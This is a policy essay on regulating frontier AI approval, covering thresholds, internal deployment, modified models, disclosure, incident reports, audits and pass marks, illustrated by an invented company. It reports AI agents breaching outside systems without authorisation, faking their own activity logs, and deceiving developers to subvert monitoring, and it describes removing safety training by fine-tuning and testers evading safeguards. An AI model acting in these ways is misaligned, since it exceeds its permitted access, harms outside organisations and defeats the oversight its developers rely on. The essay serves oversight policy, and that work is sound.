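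Developers can also make a model more capable after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists three ways to do this: letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts, connecting it to tools and memory, and compressing it so that it runs on ordinary computers. Ansari suggests that a system might need 10²⁴ training operations instead of 10²⁶ if it does enough extra computing when people use it. These figures are illustrative, but such a model would fall below the upper thresholds in all three laws. Ansari concludes that compute is still useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

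*The Closing Window* (2026) states that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. The first condition would fail if developers could spread an enormous, dangerous training run over many small clusters. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but skilled opponents might hide that traffic. Even without such evasion, EU regulators depend on developers' self-reported figures.

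Of the eight proposed international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, four specify thresholds, and the level at which they would prohibit training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One would ban training above 10²⁵, the level at which the EU begins to ask for risk assessments. The thousandfold range suggests that the drafters chose the numbers by judgement, since nobody has found a point at which danger begins.

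Tested capability is closer to what legislators care about. Toh and Jain rank three indicators, from the cheapest to measure to the most informative: compute, scores on general benchmarks, and tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or copying itself without permission. They would base decisions about the most restricted tier mainly on the tests for dangerous abilities. They also consider autonomy, since a model that acts for long periods without supervision can do more harm than an equally skilled one that only answers questions.

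A capability threshold can apply only once a model exists, and it works only if somebody tests the model properly. In the first Halden example, the number of dangerous answers rose from 3 to 61 when testers removed the model's refusals. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold would have reason to stop after the first test. California and New York require large developers to define capability thresholds but let them set the levels, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different conclusions.

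The EU considers both training compute and capability. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers cannot use safeguards to support their case, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. As the frontier advances, however, a developer could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, even though the model is just as able to help make a weapon as before.

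Company size is the easiest of the three to check, and using it spares small firms paperwork they might struggle to afford, but it is the weakest indicator of danger. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. California would still require it to publish basic facts about a frontier model on release, but not to publish a safety framework or send officials assessments of internal use.

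New York's original law would have treated that start-up differently. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Spending reflects a developer's ambitions more closely than revenue does. California's legislators acknowledged the weakness of their own approach by including a finding in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require another law.

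Someone must also be able to change the thresholds. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold itself. In California, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can tell in advance if it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Tested capability is the best guide to danger, but it meets these criteria poorly, while revenue meets all three well.

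A sensible approval rule would therefore use planned compute to decide which developers must notify the office and test their models, then use the test results to decide which models need permission. Smaller companies could have lower fees or less paperwork, but their size should not exempt a dangerous model from approval. The office would also need the power to call in a model below the compute threshold, as the Commission can.

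### Internal use before release

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how four sets of rules treated internal use as of January 2026: the EU AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. They found that the rules' scope is unclear, that assessments cannot keep up with changing systems, and that officials lack the information to know what exists.

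The scope is unclear partly because the California and New York laws require developers to review risks before using a model extensively inside the company but do not define "extensively." The word could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill covers developers whether or not they release a model, but it prohibits only release without compliance, so officials have nothing to block if a model stays inside the company.

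EU law is broader but untested. Kwon and Casper think it probably covers most internal use, because a company that builds a model into a working system "for own use" puts that system into service. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model also counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in an internal process that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses one model to help design the next could argue that the next model is not yet a product. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide whether the law covers such use.

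Even with a clear scope, a single assessment soon goes out of date. Engineers might assess a model in January, train it further on the company's code every day in February, and connect it to new tools in March. In California and New York, the developer reports on internal use every quarter by default and sets its own criteria for which changes require a new disclosure. The EU code calls for a new report after a material change, but the developer decides which changes are material. A developer could treat each change as minor even if together they greatly increased what the model can do.

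A release trigger misses internal use because officials lack information about it. Once a model is public, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so officials learn of it even if the developer tells them nothing. Internal use produces none of these signals. Officials can demand documents from a company they know is covered, but the facts that would show it is covered, such as the size of its training runs, are in those documents. Through New York's registration, officials learn the companies' names but not which models they use.

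Internal models may also be more dangerous than public ones. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often do research with versions that comply with any request, and may let models change code or start training runs. They also write that a model used to automate a company's own research may be more capable than anything the company has released. If a developer kept its strongest models internal, a rule tied to release would never apply to them.

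Kwon and Casper describe two ways to set an internal trigger without choosing between them. Legislators could base it on what a model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems, or whether it runs with fewer safeguards. This targets the relevant risks but depends on the developer's own account. Legislators could instead limit the total computation a model performs in internal use. Outsiders could verify that more easily, but a harmless model might exceed the limit while a dangerous one stayed below it.

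The rule also has to leave room for research. Engineers constantly try out unfinished models, so an office that had to approve every experiment would halt development without learning much. A workable rule could let developers run isolated tests freely but require approval before a model gets access to important company systems or helps to train its successor. The computing limit would be a backstop for uses that the developer did not declare.

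### When a changed model becomes a new product

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but people keep changing AI models. They can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), or leave it unchanged and add software that lets it search the web, run programs or operate equipment. They may do either without the original developer's help.

Small changes to a model can greatly affect its safety. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who used less than $200 of computing to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model Meta had published. Other researchers did something similar with about a hundred examples. These experiments used older models, but they show that the cost of a modification is a poor guide to its danger. A model that passed an evaluation can have many modified versions that would fail it.

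A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once it publishes the weights and others have copies. Publishing weights also has benefits, including private use, independent research and less dependence on a few companies. According to Toh and Jain, the US agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting published weights.

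The EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission holds a firm that modifies another developer's model responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The original developer's own later changes do not create a new model, however large they are, but the developer must keep assessing the risks.

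The one-third rule spares thousands of small businesses from duties they could not meet, and the Commission currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold. But the rule would not cover the $200 removal of a model's safeguards. Earlier American proposals had similar thresholds. Under California's SB 1047, which did not become law, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The first version of New York's bill, in the text from Counsel Stack, covered a model trained to imitate a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

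California and New York now ask for a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) leaves it to each large developer to explain how it decides that a change is substantial. This is flexible, but an approval system that worked the same way would let applicants decide when they need to apply. The approving office could instead write its own list of changes that need approval. Removing safeguards, adding tools that act outside the company, and markedly raising dangerous-capability scores would each require a new decision, however little computing the change took.

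The firm that changes a model may not be the one that uses it. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that developers should remain responsible for dangerous abilities, while the organisation using a model should decide on particular actions. A hospital, for example, knows its patients and legal duties better than the model's developer does. This division is reasonable for ordinary business decisions but works less well for risks to outsiders. The hospital cannot test for every ability the developer has built in, and it would not bear all the harm if the model helped someone make a pathogen.

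### One model from training to modification

In this invented example, a company called Halden plans a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. It had revenue of $800 million last year, has offices in California and New York, and intends to sell the model in the EU. Training runs from January to April, and employees start using the model in May. Halden releases it as a paid service in November and publishes the weights the following February. In March, a customer called Corvid fine-tunes a copy with 2 × 10²³ operations, removes its refusals and connects it to software that orders laboratory supplies.

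| Trigger | When it catches the model | What it misses or comes too late for |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | Before training | Identifies Halden but not the model |
| Planned compute | Before training | There is no model to test |
| Tested capability | April, if the tests are good enough | The weights exist, so someone could already steal them |
| Internal deployment | May | The office depends on Halden to report it |
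| Release | November | Six months of internal use |
| Wider access | February, before Halden publishes the weights | Three months of use by paying customers |
| Modification above one-third of compute | Never | Corvid used 1/250 of the required amount |
| Modification that removes safeguards or adds risky tools | March | The office depends on Corvid to report it |

Under existing laws, Halden would notify the European Commission before training and register in New York. Its internal use of the model from May would fall under the California and New York rules on internal risk, though Halden could dispute whether that use was "extensive". In November it would publish a report on the model. None of these steps would require permission. Publishing the unchanged weights in February would not by itself require another report in either state.

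Probably none of the three laws would apply to Corvid. The EU limit is one-third of Halden's training compute, or 5 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than Corvid used. If Corvid did not know Halden's figure, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, still 17 times what Corvid used. California and New York define a frontier developer by how much computing power a person has used to train a model, so a small fine-tuning run does not seem to be enough to qualify.

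If Halden's model had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it would fall below the California and New York thresholds but remain well above the EU's. If Halden had used the original amount of compute but had no revenue, it would not have to register in New York or send either state its assessments of internal use.

An approval office could require Corvid to apply before removing the model's refusals, but the office might never learn that Corvid existed. Its last reliable chance to intervene is in February, when a developer it already knows wants to publish the weights. Before agreeing, the office should have testers remove the refusals and attach the kinds of tools a customer might add, because anyone who downloads the model will be able to do the same.

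## Getting information that outsiders can check

Corvid could change Halden's model without the safety office knowing. Halden is easier to find, but even after the office identifies a developer, it depends on that developer for most of the facts. The developer runs the tests and decides which results to record. It also has reasons to withhold bad results, which can delay a release, help a competitor or be used in a lawsuit. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers' records are inconsistent and that some internal testing may leave no detailed record, so even an honest company may be unable to provide one.

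A regulator may have to decide without full information. It may know the laboratory but see only some of its tests. It may have complete results for a model that somebody later modifies, as Corvid did. It may never learn that the laboratory or its models exist. Even a regulator that sees every test can make the wrong decision if the tests miss a dangerous behaviour. These gaps need different remedies, because a longer report from Halden would not reveal Corvid, nor would a register of laboratories reveal a test that Halden left out.

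Leaving out failed tests can make an unsafe model much more likely to be approved. Suppose the office requires two passes of the good test from the earlier example, which unsafe models pass 30 per cent of the time. If Halden runs the test twice and reports both results, an unsafe model has a 9 per cent chance of approval. If Halden can run it five times and report only the passes, the chance rises to 47 per cent. Halden would have falsified nothing, but the office would be 98.9 per cent confident that the model was safe when the correct figure was about 95 per cent, below the 96.8 per cent it requires. If developers had to register each formal test before running it, as drug companies register trials, the office could ask what happened to the other runs.

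### What California, New York and the EU ask for

Three sets of rules set out what frontier developers should disclose: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table draws mainly on *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that California and New York require identical frameworks and model reports.

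| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Large developers publish a framework | Same as California | Developers disclose their internal governance of risk |
| Model report | Public, on release of a new or substantially modified model | Same as California | To the regulator, including how the model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate models |
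| Internal use | Large developers send a confidential risk summary every quarter | Same as California | Part of the model report |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, so officials can read them but journalists and researchers cannot get them through public records requests.

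*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published about a year after SB 53 passed, explains the reasoning behind the law. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials, in which AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this approach.

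Singer, Ziosi and colleagues found that previously hypothetical risks were documented over that first year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation. They call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials also still have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. One of the writers now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of the advisers now works at OpenAI.

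So far California has trusted AI developers more than it has checked them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

### Frameworks and model reports

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Outsiders can hold the company to the promises in it, but they cannot tell from the framework whether staff keep them. One sign of failure is that the company never publishes a document the framework promised. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of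 control. OpenAI had already rejected a similar accusation in February, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Neither accusation proves a breach, but critics could make them only because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing. Vague wording is a less visible failure, because almost any amount of testing would satisfy a promise to test "as appropriate".

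Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. California law requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The law does not define "material", and the public might not see a loosened rule until a month after it takes effect. An approving office should ask to see any change before it takes effect, especially if a release is close.

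California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator who obtains that text can then check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or just hid something embarrassing.

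Model reports describe a particular model, but the law requires little detail. DLA Piper lists the required contents as a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Nobody could judge a model's safety from that list. Large developers must also summarise the steps they took under their frameworks. These summaries are more useful, but the developers choose what to emphasise. Halden, for example, could truthfully report its 3 dangerous answers in 200 and leave out the 61 that testers got after removing the refusals. A good report would give the number of runs, the safeguards in place during each test, and any planned tests the developer skipped. If a test appears in one model's report but not in the next, the office should ask why.

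### Reporting on internal use

Reports tied to a model's release also leave out internal work that never leads to a release. Charnock and colleagues propose regular reports on any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as research, generating training data or evaluating other models. These reports would also cover publicly available models, because the risk comes partly from what a model does inside the company.

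| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | Risk of disclosing it | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of computing they use | Shows research strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Tell the regulator first and publish later; give rounded or normalised figures |
| Use | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; how much of their work people review | Reveals valuable methods and attracts criticism | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
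| Safety measures | How the company monitors models; whether testers have tried to fool the monitors | Helps intruders or misaligned models evade them | Redact the public version; send details through secure channels |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Exposes weak practices and may discourage the company from looking for more | Let outsiders review sensitive details in confidence |

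They would start with four questions that they think place little burden on companies. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them? How do the abilities of internal and public models differ? What safety measures are in place? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? The last is the hardest to answer with a general assurance, because the answer must include a number.

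Some disclosures pose a greater security risk than others. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by users or by the model itself. A company can usually describe its alignment practices without exposing a specific weakness, but an exact account of how it monitors its agents could show an attacker what the monitors miss. The company should send that account to a regulator or a vetted evaluator by encrypted transfer, as companies do with confidential papers in financial audits.

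Confidentiality means fewer people can spot a mistake. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot protect a company from a regulator who reads the details and finds the practices inadequate. It should not offer that protection, since one reason to request the details is to find inadequate practices.

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. One test for a significant change, which Charnock and colleagues take from Delaney and others, is whether it invalidates the safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If little has changed, the developer can mostly reaffirm the old argument. But important changes may come so often that developers rush their reports or file poor ones.

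Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that others can later use against them. They also concede that a company could understate its risks if nobody could check. Their view of the incentives seems too hopeful, because a record deters only if somebody can eventually compare it with the facts, and outsiders see less of a developer's internal use of AI than of anything else it does.

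### Incident reports and the delay at OpenAI

Incident reports are supposed to tell officials about failures that no test predicted. This system can fail even when a company eventually discloses what happened, as OpenAI's 2026 agent incident shows. OpenAI had a sign of the problem in May, when the first unauthorised traffic occurred, but an audit revealed its significance only in July. No office outside the company had a report during those roughly two months. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible.

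In the state's view, the audit did not trigger a legal duty to report either. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The reason is how the law defines a critical safety incident. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

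The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena, writing when few details were public, thought the deception was arguable and the higher risk was the hardest element to show. Their main objection is that nobody can settle such questions without the facts that a report is meant to supply. Legislators chose to narrow some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

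A report might not have explained much anyway. New York asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement", and asks whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena would also ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the breach went undetected, and whether the company had seen similar events before. To answer the last question, OpenAI would have had to mention the traffic in May.

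Reporting deadlines do not prevent developers from recognizing incidents late. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor described the 72-hour deadline as running from when a developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. A company that sees signs of an incident but does not understand them therefore misses no deadline, and it may have a reason not to look too closely.

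An observable trigger would work better. If a model reaches a network it has no permission to use, the developer could send a brief notice within days, even if it doesn't yet know why this happened, and a full account later. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same two steps for cases where a detailed early report would interfere with containing the problem. One strange connection may mean little, but an office that receives notices from several developers might recognise a pattern that none of them could see alone. This would also produce many false alarms. Developers could combine minor events into periodic, anonymised reports, and the office would need staff who can tell which events matter.

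Companies' files already contain some evidence that no one has looked for. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An office could require such searches at regular intervals, so that they don't depend on another company's disclosure.

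An incident system is failing if victims and journalists regularly learn of incidents before the office does. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual anonymised incident reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If the first report lists few incidents or none, that would be another warning sign, because it would more likely reflect a narrow definition of an incident than a lack of incidents.

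### Employees and demands for documents

Employees may know about a test that no document mentions, or an objection that a manager overruled. A whistleblower can tell an office where to look, although one person rarely sees the whole company and may misread what they see. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused laboratories of racing towards self-improving systems. Such a warning attracts attention, but an examiner needs specifics, such as the name of a model and the date of a test.

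SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other engineers would have to rely on more general employment law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

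California's Attorney General must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 2027, but a low number of reports could mean either that companies behave well or that employees are afraid to report. If people speak up only after they resign, fear is the more likely explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record who challenged each important decision and show those names only to an outside supervisor, so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it. The supervisor could then check whether a challenge came before the decision or whether somebody added it to the file afterwards.

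Documents can confirm what an employee alleges. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the incident but got little. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used a stronger tool, serving the company with an investigative subpoena, which is a formal legal demand for information (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October).

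A subpoena can force a company to hand over emails and drafts it would never publish, but only if those records exist and investigators know roughly what to ask for. Weeks missing from the records, summaries in place of raw data, or thousands of irrelevant pages suggest that the process is failing. Subpoenas also tend to come after the damage is done, whereas an approving office can refuse to start its review until the applicant has supplied the documents.

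### Direct access and audit

Outsiders with direct access can test a model or its safeguards themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of the software that blocks dangerous requests. The testers found ways around it, and the companies used the findings to strengthen it. METR has also compared risks from internal use of AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models.

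A company's own report might not have contained these findings. But outside testers can examine only what their agreement with the company allows. After the OpenAI incident, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with the company's permission. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. The investigation therefore revealed much about what the agents did but very little about why the company took so long to understand it.

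The researchers disclosed those limits, so readers could allow for them. Other evaluators should also state which version of the model they tested, how long they tested it, which safeguards were removed, and which requests the company refused. Outside access becomes a form of publicity if the developer chooses all the questions.

An audit goes further by comparing what a company says with what it did. An auditor can take a test result from a published report, find the original run and look for other runs that the company left out. The prospect of an audit may also change behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Vinten and others, who found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

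Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year. California has since passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, with criteria for choosing them due by May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or verifier. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a state report recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. These measures would fill much of the gap that the Carnegie report identified, but the legislature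 would have to act on the recommendations.

Audits can still mislead. If the company picks the files, the auditor may confirm every statement in them without seeing the files that matter most. An auditor whom the company appoints and pays also has a reason to avoid hard questions. If a journalist discovers an incident after a series of clean reports, that is strong evidence that the auditors looked in the wrong places. Auditors should draw their own random sample from the raw logs, including tests that no report mentions, and should be able to interview staff without a manager present.

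Even raw logs need protection. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. If an auditor checks a report against a faked log, the two could agree and both be wrong. Developers should therefore keep a second copy, made automatically as events occur, on systems that the models under test cannot reach. Auditors should confirm that the models cannot reach those systems before relying on the logs.

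## Setting the pass mark and judging the evidence

Even if Halden's test logs are complete and honest, two competent officials could read them and disagree about whether to release the model, so the rules have to specify in advance how they decide.

Approval structures need a standard, such as the limit of 20 dangerous answers in 200 that the office set for Halden. They also need a burden of proof, which determines the outcome when the evidence is unclear. Unclear results lead to a refusal if Halden must show that its model is safe, but to a release if the office must show that the model is dangerous. Results for frontier models are often unclear, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the standard does.

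A deadline protects developers from an office that never answers, but the rules must also cover what happens if the office misses it. Under American merger control, a merger can proceed if the regulator doesn't respond in time. Publishing a model's weights should instead require explicit approval, because otherwise an understaffed office would approve by default the releases it had no time to examine. A small trial that the office could stop later could reasonably proceed once the deadline passes.

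The office also needs the option of limited approval. It might let Halden serve fifty vetted customers for three months, and specify a test result that would end the permission early. Conditions that apply from the first day are worth more than promises of later work, because many drug companies left their promised studies unfinished.

### China's numerical bar

China already applies pass marks to AI services that the public can use. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, describes two procedures, filing and registration, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people applies through the regulator's local office, and the national office completes the filing. If an app only calls a model that another company has already filed, the local office registers the app instead.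 Apps already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

This is officially a filing for the record, but it seems to work more like a permit. According to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months. Just recording a company's details would not take that long.

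The technical requirements are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025). It covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. An annex on how to carry out the assessment takes up more than half of its pages. Providers do much of the assessment themselves. The standard's 2024 predecessor, in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, applies to providers "carrying out safety assessments" of their own services.

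A consultancy's guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), gives figures for two sets of test questions. One contains 500 questions the service should refuse to answer. Testers sample 300 of them, and the service must refuse at least 95 per cent. The other contains 500 questions the service should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. The second set prevents a provider from passing by making its service refuse everything.

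A sample of 300 forbidden questions is large enough to catch a careless provider. A service passes if it answers no more than 15 of them. One that would answer 3 per cent of all such questions has about a 98 per cent chance of passing, and one that would answer 7 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance. But 300 questions are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if a service refused them all, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. That rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people.

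The system has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the regulator had registered 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, along with 955 registered applications. The Cyberspace Administration of China completed 133 filings in September and October alone. Its notice does not count refusals or withdrawals, so outsiders cannot tell how many services are refused or how many providers give up before a decision.

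The tests mostly concern the content a service generates. Tech Jacks Solutions counts 31 risk categories, and the standard's annex on risks covers training data and generated content. The government's idea of safety is also broader than physical harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a companion draft on training data. Its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A service could therefore fail for political speech that other countries protect.

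A high refusal rate also does not show what a model could do if someone removed its refusals, as testers did with Halden's model. Question-and-answer tests reveal little about agents that run programs, and a filing rule for public services does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The standard may also be hard to enforce. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation of the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

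Chinese experts have also called for tests that go beyond content. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of mainly Chinese contributors led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance and ensuring that operators can restrict a system, return to an earlier version or shut it down. The group assessed 24 countries and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or verifying companies' claims.

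### Measuring risk instead of answers

Older industries usually state the acceptable level of risk as a probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Safety regulators commonly require operators to reduce a risk between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

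Engineers have to calculate a risk as small as the aviation figure by breaking it into parts, because measuring it in flight would take too long. To be 95 per cent confident of the figure, testers would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In nuclear power, engineers trace an accident back to the faults that could cause it, follow each fault forward to its possible outcomes, and estimate the probability of each step.

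AI developers rarely set limits of this kind and mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as a level of skill in biology that triggers extra safeguards. An office can use such a threshold to judge what a model might help someone do, but not how many people would try or whether other defences would stop them. Developers also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues contrast Meta, which treats some thresholds as reasons not to release a model or to stop developing it, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which add safeguards at each level. The same test result could therefore stop a release at one company and lead to a stronger filter at another.

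Some researchers are trying to connect capability to harm. One method that Ziosi and colleagues describe starts with a scenario, such as a criminal group extorting money from small businesses, and breaks it into steps. Researchers estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, then use test results to estimate how much a model would help. They have modelled nine cybersecurity risks this way. The method suits cybercrime better than loss of control over an AI system, for which there is hardly any historical data.

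Many developers instead measure marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be what a person could do without AI, what a competitor's model can do, or what the developer's own previous model could do. This is useful if the baseline stays fixed. But if an office lets each new model be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though no release breaks the rule. An office should fix a baseline from before the first model, or at least publish the accumulated change.

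The limit should also allow for testers' mistakes. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin to cover later improvements to a model, tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave this margin out. If Halden's office thought a determined attacker might get 50% more dangerous answers than its testers did, it should lower the limit from 20 to 13.

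It is also unclear how to combine different risks into one decision. Some industries allow a new danger if a change elsewhere reduces risk by at least as much. That makes sense when both dangers are of the same kind, such as factory fires, but it is harder to defend for AI, where an office could have to weigh a lower risk of fraud against a higher risk of a pandemic. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For an approving office, the safer rule is to refuse approval if any one catastrophic risk is unacceptable, because the office then doesn't have to decide how much of one harm offsets another.

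### Safety cases

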